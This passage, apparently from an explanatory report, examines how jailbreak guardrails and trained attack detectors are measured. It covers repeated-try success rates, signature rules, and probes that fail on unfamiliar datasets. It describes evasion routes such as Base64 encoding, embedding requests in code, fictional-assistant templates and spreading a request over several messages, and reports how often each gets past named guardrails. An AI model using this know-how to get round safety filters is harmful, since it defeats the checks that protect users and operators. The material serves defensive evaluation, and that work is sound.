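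This slow decline is approximately a power law, with the share of targets that withstand k tries proportional to 1/k^α. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that even though the chance of repeated failure on any single target falls exponentially, such a curve can arise when enough targets have attack success rates close to zero.

All the columns start at 1%, so a test with one try per target could not tell them apart. Such a test could also rank attacks in the wrong order. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes simple random changes to the text was less successful on the first try than a more sophisticated method, but had overtaken it by the 15th. With 100 tries per target, their model predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The predictions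 apply to the requests, attack and model they came from, and Feng and colleagues warn that different requests may change the fitted values.

Repeated tests also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, it will report a success on 63% of targets after 1,000 tries each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent the same harmful requests many times without changing them. The measured success rate was 100% when the researchers only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Even the lower figures suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request the next time.

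Real attempts are seldom independent. A typical filter returns the same result for the same text, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing, and the attacker has to change it. If he learns from each failure, his chances improve and the formula underestimates them. If the company suspends his account after five blocked prompts, the formula overestimates his chances, unless he can easily open another account.

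### A proof that some prompt will always get through

If attackers can keep trying and can invent new families, it is natural to ask whether any guardrail could stop them all. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a journal published the paper in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The proof uses a later version of the theorem, by Gregory Chaitin, that concerns the length of computer programs:

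1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words to it.
2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it must therefore be true that no program of n bits or fewer prints them.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for some particular prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
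4. That program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would print a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify such a proof, although infinitely many of the statements are true.

From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would block it. A guardrail can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it. The paper itself defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A filter whose single rule is to block every input is a counterexample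 to the conclusion, since no prompt gets past it.

Nobody would use that filter, so a more convincing impossibility result has to take its uselessness into account. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) does this for guardrails that check the programs an agent tries to run. It argues that if "dangerous" is defined by what a program does, any guardrail must either miss some dangerous programs or make some other mistake, such as blocking harmless ones. It also argues that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. These results are about programs, so they don't automatically apply to a filter that reads a customer's messages.

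Vassilev has a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would be finite too. No one could ever compile that list, but this is because of the amount of work required and has little to do with Gödel's theorem.

Vassilev's conclusion is probably still true of any guardrail that people would want to use. A request can be disguised in a huge number of ways, and Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences they attacked. But even a flawless proof that a successful prompt exists wouldn't show how hard it is to find. Every password-protected account can be opened with the right string of characters, but it can still be secure if guessing that string would take a thousand years. The theorem would hold equally for a guardrail that fails on the second try and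 one that withstands a year of expert effort.

Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to construct an exploit. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he says the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. This goal is sensible, but a catalogue block rate does not measure progress towards it, because the attacks in the catalogue have already been found and cost almost nothing to reuse.

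### When the catalogue figure is the right one

Attacks are easy to reuse, which is also why a catalogue block rate is sometimes exactly what a buyer needs, for instance if a shop's chatbot mostly attracts bored customers with copied prompts. In the same announcement, Vassilev says that once someone has found a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness. If far more attackers copy attacks than invent them, the share of new families may be small enough to ignore.

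Suppose one attack in 200 on the shop's chatbot comes from a new family, and the guardrail again blocks 98% of known attacks and 35% of new ones. Its overall block rate is then 97.7%. Out of 1,000 attacks a month, about 23 get past the guardrail, compared with the 20 expected from the catalogue figure.

The known families must also appear in roughly the same proportions as in the catalogue. If they don't, the shop can estimate the proportions from its own logs and put them into the formula. Prompt Guard's block rate on Wang and colleagues' nine attacks was 50% when every attempt counted equally. If nine-tenths of a shop's attackers used prompts like those from JailbreakHub and the rest spread their requests over a conversation, as in ActorAttack, the block rate would be about 90%.

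If the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot, an average is the right measure, because each successful attack does a small and roughly equal amount of damage and the total depends on how many succeed. In that case, 23 attacks getting past the guardrail in a month may be tolerable. But if the chatbot can also issue refunds, a single customer with a new trick could cost the shop more than all the copied prompts together.

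## Signature matching and the delay before a new attack is covered

A signature is a pattern taken from a known attack, which a filter stores and compares with new inputs. In the crudest case, a vendor could store every attack in a catalogue of 1,000 and block exact copies. The filter would block 100% of that catalogue with almost no false positives, but an attacker could get past it by adding a comma. Most signatures are harder to evade. Antivirus programs, lists of fraudulent websites and intrusion detection systems, which watch a network or computer for signs of a break-in, have relied on signatures for decades, so their record shows how defences built from past attacks have coped with new ones.

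### From a captured attack to a rule

A signature usually goes through five steps:

1. Someone captures a copy of the attack. A customer may forward a suspicious email, or an antivirus program may send an unfamiliar file to its maker.
2. An analyst looks for a pattern that the attack contains and harmless data rarely does.
3. The analyst runs the pattern over a large collection of harmless data and narrows it if it matches too much.
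4. The vendor sends the finished signature to its customers' products.
5. Each product compares new inputs with its stored signatures and blocks or reports any match.

As Seo and Yoon (2023) point out in *Generative Intrusion Detection and Prevention on Data Stream*, analysts derive these patterns from past attacks by painstaking manual work, so no signature exists when a new attack arrives. They also describe faster methods that automatically extract frequently repeated strings from a data stream. These could save analysts time, but they can't pick up an attack until it is fairly common. Harmless messages also contain repeated strings, so someone still has to test the results.

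Signatures remain popular partly because they take little compute. A computer can look up a stored pattern almost instantly, whereas a guard model has to run every message through a neural network. Blocks made by signatures are also easy to explain. When a signature blocks a harmless message, an analyst can see which pattern matched and correct or delete it. It is much harder to find out why a trained classifier flagged a message, or to fix the mistake without causing others.

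### How much rewording a rule tolerates

Suppose a customer gets the bookshop's chatbot to give away an ending by typing "Tell me how the book ends." The developers consider three ways of blocking that request. An exact hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole message. It blocks only exact copies, because changing a single character changes the fingerprint. A phrase rule blocks any message that contains "tell me how the book ends", regardless of capitalization. A keyword rule blocks any message that contains "book" and a word beginning with "end".

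| Message | Asks for the ending? | Exact hash | Phrase rule | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me how the book ends. | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Please tell me how the book ends | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| How does this book end? | Yes | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Who turns out to be the killer? | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Don't tell me how the book ends, but is it sad? | No | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
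| When does your book sale end? | No | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

Each looser rule stops one more way of asking but also blocks one more innocent customer, including one who asked not to hear the ending. The question about the killer gets past all three rules because it shares almost no words with the original. The developers could add a rule for "killer", but then customers could no longer ask for a book about killer whales.

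Exact hashes work best when attackers reuse something without changing it. Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous web addresses built into Chrome, Firefox and Safari, stores its entries as hashes. Many of those addresses lead to phishing sites, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a phishing campaign aimed at Instagram users in which the attackers changed the destination address nine times within 24 hours. Someone would have had to find and list each new address separately.

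Antivirus companies have the same problem with malicious files, because many malware authors use programs that alter every copy. A signature can still match the altered copies if it describes what they have in common. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), a study of attacks on Windows computers, links 127 different files to a single Symantec signature for a flaw in Microsoft Paint. A list of exact hashes would have needed 127 entries and would still have missed the next variant. The study's search relied on exact hashes and missed 24 exploited flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported. Most of the exploits it missed came in constantly changing files.

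A guardrail can tolerate more rewording if it compares meanings rather than strings. In similarity search, a language model converts each stored attack prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The guardrail converts each new prompt in the same way and finds the stored attack that it most resembles:

s(x) = max over i of (x · aᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

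Here x is the new prompt's embedding and aᵢ is the embedding of stored attack i. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The guardrail blocks the prompt if s(x) is above a chosen threshold.

Similarity search might well stop "How does the story finish?", which none of the three rules would. But it might also stop the customer who doesn't want to hear the ending, because her message is on the same subject and uses most of the same words. Raising the similarity threshold would let her message through, along with more reworded attacks. Some attacks may not resemble any stored prompt. Examples include a request for a crossword with the culprit's name in it, a message in cipher, and a request spread over several innocent-looking messages.

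### Old and new attacks in the same test

In 1998, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a test that separated old attacks from new ones. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes how they simulated the network traffic of a small Air Force base and launched attacks on its computers. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, which they used to write or train detection rules. They then ran their systems on two more weeks of unlabelled traffic. It contained 120 attacks, including some types that were missing from the first seven weeks.

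These systems raise alarms rather than block attacks, so their detection rate is the equivalent of a block rate. Lippmann and colleagues averaged the results of the two best systems in each of four attack categories, at a setting that allowed 10 false alarms a day. The systems detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks, depending on the category. They detected fewer than 25% of new attacks in two categories, denial of service (putting a machine or service out of action) and attacks that give an outsider access to a machine.

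The systems missed some attacks that should have been easy to notice. One new attack sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds, and almost every system missed it. Most also missed a variation on an old attack whose only important change was that the attacker downloaded smaller files. The three best systems completely missed nine of the 15 new attack types, including all four that Lippmann and colleagues invented for the test.

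The systems detected new probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, about as well as old ones. Like the old probes, the new ones usually tried more than 100 addresses or ports in a short time. The systems also detected new attacks in which an ordinary user takes full control of a machine about as well as old attacks of that kind. The new attacks exploited different flaws, but many then opened the same kind of command session, which left recognisable traces in the traffic. A rule based on those traces could detect an attack that the rule's developers had never encountered.

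The size of the drop is uncertain, because there were only 43 denial-of-service attacks and 22 attacks by outsiders. Lippmann and colleagues put the margin of error for whole categories at 12 to 18 percentage points, and it must be wider for the old and new attacks separately. Still, the drop is too large to be due to chance. In a second round in 1999, which used 58 attack types, systems again detected previously unseen attacks poorly (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*).

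The 1998 test also showed that signatures, despite their reputation, do not always have few false positives. The best system overall used hand-written signatures and detected about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. For comparison, Lippmann and colleagues ran a simple filter, similar to many products of the time, that counted 30 suspicious keywords such as "permission denied". Even at 500 false alarms a day, it detected fewer than 30% of the attacks in which a user took control of a machine. With about 66,000 normal sessions a day, 500 false alarms is a false positive rate of under 1%, but Lippmann and colleagues considered it far too many for staff to check.

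The simulation is now very old, and all the groups had seen weeks of traffic from the same artificial network, which probably helped them. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) tested a real product, Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion detection system. Holm gave it an old official rule set and ran 356 severe attacks against it. In theory, the rules covered 173 of the attacks but not the other 183, which were new. Antivirus testers have used the same design, freezing a product's signatures on a certain date and testing it on malware that appeared later.

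Holm found that Snort detected 54% of the known attacks and 17% of the new ones, which is evidence against the common claim that signatures can't detect new attacks. Esler (2013), who worked for Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, gives one explanation in *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a message to the Snort mailing list. When the company's researchers set out to write a rule for a vulnerability, they "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered it. This is a vendor's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits Holm's result.

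Holm also looked at how easily attackers could evade the signatures that had matched new attacks and how prone those signatures were to false alarms. Taking both into account, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%. Comparing that figure with the 54% for known attacks would be unfair, because the signatures for known attacks might also do worse under the same scrutiny. Even so, 54% is a poor result, since almost half of the attacks that the rules supposedly covered got past them. A vendor's claim to have a rule for an attack therefore does not guarantee that the rule will stop it.

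### How long discovery takes

A new attack can succeed until the target's filter has a rule for it. The delay is the time it takes to discover the attack, write a rule, and get the rule working in every customer's product. Discovery can take by far the longest, as Bilge and Dumitras found when they studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it.

Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million computers whose owners used Symantec's antivirus software and had agreed to share data. Symantec had recorded the programs these computers downloaded, whether or not they seemed harmful at the time. After Symantec identified a file as malicious, the researchers could search the old records for its first appearance and compare that date with the date the flaw it exploited became public.

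Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a reported mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. (The dates they list for the 18 flaws give a mean of about 360 days.) The true durations are probably longer because the records only went back to February 2008, and some of the attacks may have begun before then. The figures also cover only the time before disclosure, and customers often had to wait longer for a signature.

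Few people were attacked during the ten months without protection. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. That comparison is rough because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Even so, a signature that arrived too late for the first targets could still protect most of the later ones. When the study ended, 58% of the signatures linked to these flaws were still detecting attacks.

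### Most phishing victims arrive early

Phishing attacks are much shorter than zero-day attacks, but most of their victims arrive before anyone has detected them. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, followed attacks that impersonated one large financial company between October 2018 and September 2019. Many of the fake pages loaded images or scripts from the company's real website, so its servers had a record of people visiting them. On average, anti-phishing organisations detected an attack 8 hours and 44 minutes after the first victim's visit. By then, 63% of the victims had already visited the site. (The count includes only people whose accounts criminals later broke into or used for fraud.)

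Browser warnings then took several more hours to reach everyone. One hour after detection, the attacks were still 72% as effective as just before it. That figure fell to 44% after two hours and below 10% after about seven.

Because of these delays, a blocklist's block rate can greatly overstate how many victims it protects. A list tested a day after detection might block 100% of these sites. But 63% of the victims had visited before detection, so the list could have protected at most 37% of them, even with instant browser warnings. The same problem arises with any signature-based filter when a tester uses today's signatures on last month's attacks. A fair test of protection against new attacks would use the signatures customers had when each attack first appeared.

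Oest and colleagues studied attacks on only one company, and their method could detect only about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at it. Lee and colleagues object that most phishing sites do not load files from the company they imitate, so the timing may be different for other attacks. They followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months and found that Google's list included only 18.4% of them. Google took 4.5 days on average to detect the ones it listed. Half of the sites went offline within about five and a half hours after the researchers started following them, and Lee and colleagues report that 84% were gone before Google detected them.

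These addresses all came from a feed run by an industry association, so other organisations had already discovered them. The main failure was that the information did not reach the list that most browsers use. According to Lee and colleagues, Google does not have access to the association's feed and finds phishing sites independently. A defence can therefore miss an attack that is new to its vendor but already known to others.

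Lee and colleagues did not count victims, but the 18.4% probably understates how many people the list protected. The sites that Google detected stayed online for an average of 56 hours, compared with 36 for the others. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so a list that concentrated on big attacks could miss most sites and still protect most people.

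*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports longer delays for 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between 2021 and 2024. Domains that attackers had registered themselves appeared on a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration. Attackers may register a domain well before they use it, so victims were not necessarily at risk for all of that time. For legitimate domains that attackers had hijacked, the median was 86 days, which must include some time before the hijacking.

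The recent studies show that late detection is still a problem, even though browsers now check addresses automatically. However, these studies don't establish that blocklists have become slower since 2019, because they measured different things. Oest and colleagues measured the time from the first victim's visit until anyone detected the attack. Lim and colleagues measured from registration, and Lee and colleagues looked at a single list.

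### When attackers and software faults add to the delay

Attackers can deliberately delay discovery. Many phishing sites show a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security company's automated scanner. In the *PhishTime* experiment, researchers tested several evasion techniques by setting up their own phishing sites and reporting them. The techniques delayed blocklisting by an average of up to 2 hours and 58 minutes and made detection up to 19% less likely. In Oest and colleagues' study, the average attack lasted only 21 hours from the first victim to the last, so an extra three hours could be valuable to the attacker.

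Faults in the defenders' systems can have a similar effect. During the *PhishTime* experiment, blocklists began catching fewer sites, apparently because PayPal's detection system had stopped working properly. PayPal fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. *PhishFarm*, an earlier experiment, reports that blocklists did not work as intended in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Someone who tested only the desktop versions would have overestimated the protection, especially as mobile devices accounted for over 60% of victims' visits in Oest and colleagues' data.

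Guardrails that rely on stored prompts face the same delays. Discovery may be particularly slow because someone who extracts a forbidden answer from a chatbot has no reason to tell anyone, whereas a bank's customer will eventually notice missing money. Companies that keep logs could adapt Bilge and Dumitras's method to find out how long discovery takes. Whenever a new jailbreak became known, they could search old conversations for its first use and count how many times it had succeeded before they added a rule or retrained their guardrail. The count would be a minimum, since it would leave out jailbreaks nobody had recognised yet and reworded versions the search missed.

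## Why trained detectors do worse on unfamiliar datasets

Signatures depend on patterns that analysts pick out by hand. Developers can instead train a detector on prompts labeled as attacks or harmless. Because the detector learns what many attacks have in common, it can often catch reworded attacks that a signature would miss. But it can also learn to rely on any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless prompts in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with attacking.

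Suppose the bookshop trains a detector on 1,000 attacks copied from a forum and 1,000 harmless messages from its own inbox. Nearly all the harmless messages contain a greeting and an order number, and the attacks contain neither. A detector that checked only for greetings and order numbers would label almost all of these messages correctly. It would also do well on messages the shop set aside for testing, because those came from the same forum and inbox. But it would let through a customer who said hello and gave her order number before asking for the murderer's name, and it would block a regular who skipped the greeting.

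Researchers call an accidental cue of this kind a shortcut. Shortcuts are easiest to learn when a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless, because a detector that recognises the dataset then has the right label for every prompt in it. Many public datasets are like this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets and merged two very similar ones. Of the resulting 17, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed.

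### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's collection contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, and the harmless prompts include company emails and everyday questions. The detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. For the main results, Fomin ran every prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the final layer's activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression:

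p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training determines w and b, and the function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the prompt is probably an attack.

Fomin's main measure is AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5.

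Researchers usually estimate AUC by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four parts and test on the fifth, and then repeat until they have tested every part. The detector never trains on the prompts in its own test, but it does train on thousands of others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes that advantage:

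1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new detector on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other datasets.
5. Report the result for each dataset, and pool the scores to calculate an overall AUC.

In Fomin's notation, the result for dataset Dᵢ is:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D∖Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

D∖Dᵢ means every dataset except Dᵢ, f is the detector, and the metric can be accuracy, AUC or something else.

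The probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. This means the chance that it ranks a random harmless prompt as more likely to be an attack than a random attack rises from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two small Qwen models. All four models had an AUC above 0.99 under cross-validation, so those results didn't show that some would do much worse than others on unfamiliar data.

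Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison for each dataset separately:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
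| Enron | Ordinary company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are hard to predict from the ordinary test. The probe's scores on SafeGuard and Jayavibhav were only about three points apart when it had trained on both, but nearly 28 points apart when it had not.

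The Enron result suggests how a shortcut could arise. When Fomin left out the Enron emails, most of the remaining training emails contained attacks, because one of the other email sources is entirely malicious and another is 95% malicious. The probe then flagged 17% of the Enron emails as attacks, compared with under 1% when it had trained on similar ones. Presumably it had learned to associate emails with attacks. A developer who noticed this could add harmless emails from another company, so LODO may underestimate how well a detector would work in a product whose developers know what kind of text it will receive.

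Some of the fall in AUC may also come from the pooling. Each left-out dataset gets its scores from a different detector, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale. But pooling cannot explain the falls in accuracy on individual datasets. Datasets with only one kind of label don't fully explain them either. On five of the mixed datasets, the average gap was 12.5 points of accuracy. (Fomin excluded the sixth because it is 95% malicious.)

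An AUC of 0.912 can overstate how well a detector would work in a product, because AUC covers every threshold and a product has to use one. With the threshold set to flag 3.0% of harmless prompts, Fomin's probe caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of indirect prompt injections from left-out datasets. With it set to flag 0.4%, the probe caught about 20% of each. A busy chatbot might need the stricter setting, since harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. The best threshold also varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a developer who tunes the threshold on familiar prompts may choose badly for new ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes other recent work that fixes a single threshold at a low false positive rate and then tests detectors by LODO.

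### Unfamiliar sources and unfamiliar techniques

When one dataset is left out, the remaining datasets may still contain similar attacks, so Fomin also left out whole categories, such as all the jailbreak datasets together. This reduced the overall AUC by a further 2.8 points, much less than the 8.4 points lost in moving from cross-validation to LODO. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on indirect prompt injections. For these categories, most of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar source rather than from withholding related attacks.

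Plain harmful requests were an exception. Accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of such requests, out of the training data. When only AdvBench was left out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests, probably because the training data still included similar requests from HarmBench. A good LODO result can therefore reflect similarity between the left-out dataset and one still in the training data. Fomin warns that LODO understates the problem when datasets were built the same way.

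Probes do much worse when their training data is less varied. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, a setting where shortcuts are easiest to learn. (This is a different team from the one that compared jailbreak guardrails.) A probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate on prompts from the same two datasets, but it caught only 41.7% of requests from AdvBench and 29.0% from HarmBench. Larger language models did not help. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, trained with a different harmful dataset, caught 0.4% of AdvBench requests.

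Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested what the probes were reacting to. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench, again using Llama 3.1 8B, still flagged 79% of these innocent requests, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them to change their structure too. The probe flagged 99.5% of the original requests, so the content did matter a little, but phrasing was clearly a large part of what it had learned.

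In the same study, a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the words and short phrases in a prompt, was usually over 95% accurate on familiar data. Because such a simple method can score almost as well as a probe, a high score on these datasets is no evidence that a probe detects more than wording. However, the result does not prove that probes use the same simple cues.

### What Fomin could and could not explain

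A detector can exploit the source of a prompt only if the source is recognisable. To test whether it is, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the language model's activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which people can interpret more easily. Guessing at random among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

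So the cues are available, but that does not prove that the attack detector relies on them. Fomin looked for shortcuts by comparing each feature's weight in the full detector with its weight when one dataset was missing:

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full detector, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. An rⱼ near 1 means that the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if rⱼ was below 0.5, meaning that it lost more than half its weight in at least one of these retrainings. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts. Stricter or looser cut-offs would give between 7 and 28.

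Removing these 14 features barely changed the results on left-out datasets. The average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. If the features caused the gap, removing them should have had a larger effect. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for the missing ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The gap is well established, but the idea that particular shortcuts cause it is still a hypothesis.

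Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama 3.1 8B and the last in the table on Gemma 3 27B:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector during training for using features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 points |
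| Give prompts from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Remove 22 shortcut features | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came close to eliminating the gap, although Fomin did not try every possible setting. Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset lowered the score more than removing 16 random directions, which lowered it by only 0.02 points on average. The dataset-identifying directions must therefore also carry some information about attacks. For example, a collection of attempts to extract a password is easy to recognise partly because so many of its prompts are requests for a password. A developer cannot delete everything that identifies a prompt's source without also deleting some of the evidence that it is an attack.

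Fomin points out that LODO, like any static evaluation, doesn't test a detector against attackers who adapt to it. A small gap between cross-validation and LODO scores therefore shows only that the detector works on prompts from another collection.

### The same requests in disguise

Datasets differ in subject, style and difficulty at once, so it is hard to tell why a detector does worse on one of them. A test can hold the subject constant by disguising the same requests in several ways. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdaptiveGuard* with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They took 100 unsafe prompts in plain English and applied three types of attack that they describe as unseen during the guardrail's training.

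| Form of the 100 requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| Wrapped in a template with a fictional assistant | 50% |
| Embedded in program code | 20% |
| Encoded in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits | 12% |

With only 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, but the drop for code and Base64 is far larger. The requests are the same in every row, so differences in subject can't explain the drop.

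Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. Encoded text could be hard for a small model to read even after it has been trained on examples. Yang and colleagues propose a guardrail that updates itself when it meets unfamiliar prompts, partly on the assumption that more training will help. Some of the disguised requests might also have failed without a guardrail, because the model it protects has to work out what they mean.

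### New prompts for ten guardrails

Fomin and Wang, Wei and colleagues trained their own probes, so they knew what was in the training data, but a buyer of a finished guardrail usually doesn't. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten finished guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

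Accuracy is misleading here because it counts harmless prompts correctly allowed as well as attacks blocked. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so the accuracy of a guardrail that allowed everything would fall from 38% to 7% without the guardrail becoming any worse at catching attacks. Block rates for the attacks alone can be estimated from Young's totals. The ranges for new attacks cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

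| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Block rate, public attacks | Block rate, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's 26-point fall in accuracy mostly disappears when only attacks are counted, because it blocked roughly a fifth of both the public and the new ones. Qwen3Guard still did much worse on the new attacks, blocking about a third of them compared with nine-tenths of the public ones.

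Young suggests that developers may have trained some guardrails on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination, but concedes that the study cannot prove it. The professional wording of the new prompts is another possible cause. Results on the public prompts are also evidence against contamination as the only explanation. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on categories of plain requests from JailbreakBench, but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. If publication alone made prompts easy to recognise, the guardrails should have done better on those jailbreaks, so it seems to matter more whether a prompt states its purpose openly.

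Some of the new prompts may not be attacks in the ordinary sense. One of Young's published examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Either a criminal or a company's head of security could ask that. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on how to label the new prompts. But a guardrail receives only the text of the message, and a company that blocked every such question would annoy many innocent customers.

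The 145 new prompts are also a small sample, and Young puts the margin of error at 8.2 points. Young wrote the prompts with particular weaknesses in mind, too. Qwen3Guard's loss is much too large to be sampling error. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point loss is within the margin, so it may not be a real decline.

A guardrail that scores low on public prompts will usually have a small gap between that score and its score on new ones, so a small gap is a poor reason to buy it. Young concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had a small gap, generalises best and may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard against new attacks. But its accuracy on the public prompts was only 56.2%. A sister model, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, fell 37.9 points, from 84.8% on the public prompts to 46.9% on the new ones, and still finished only about three points below Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B on the new prompts. It also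 handled more of the harmless prompts correctly. The score on new attacks and the false positive rate are better guides for a buyer than the size of the gap.

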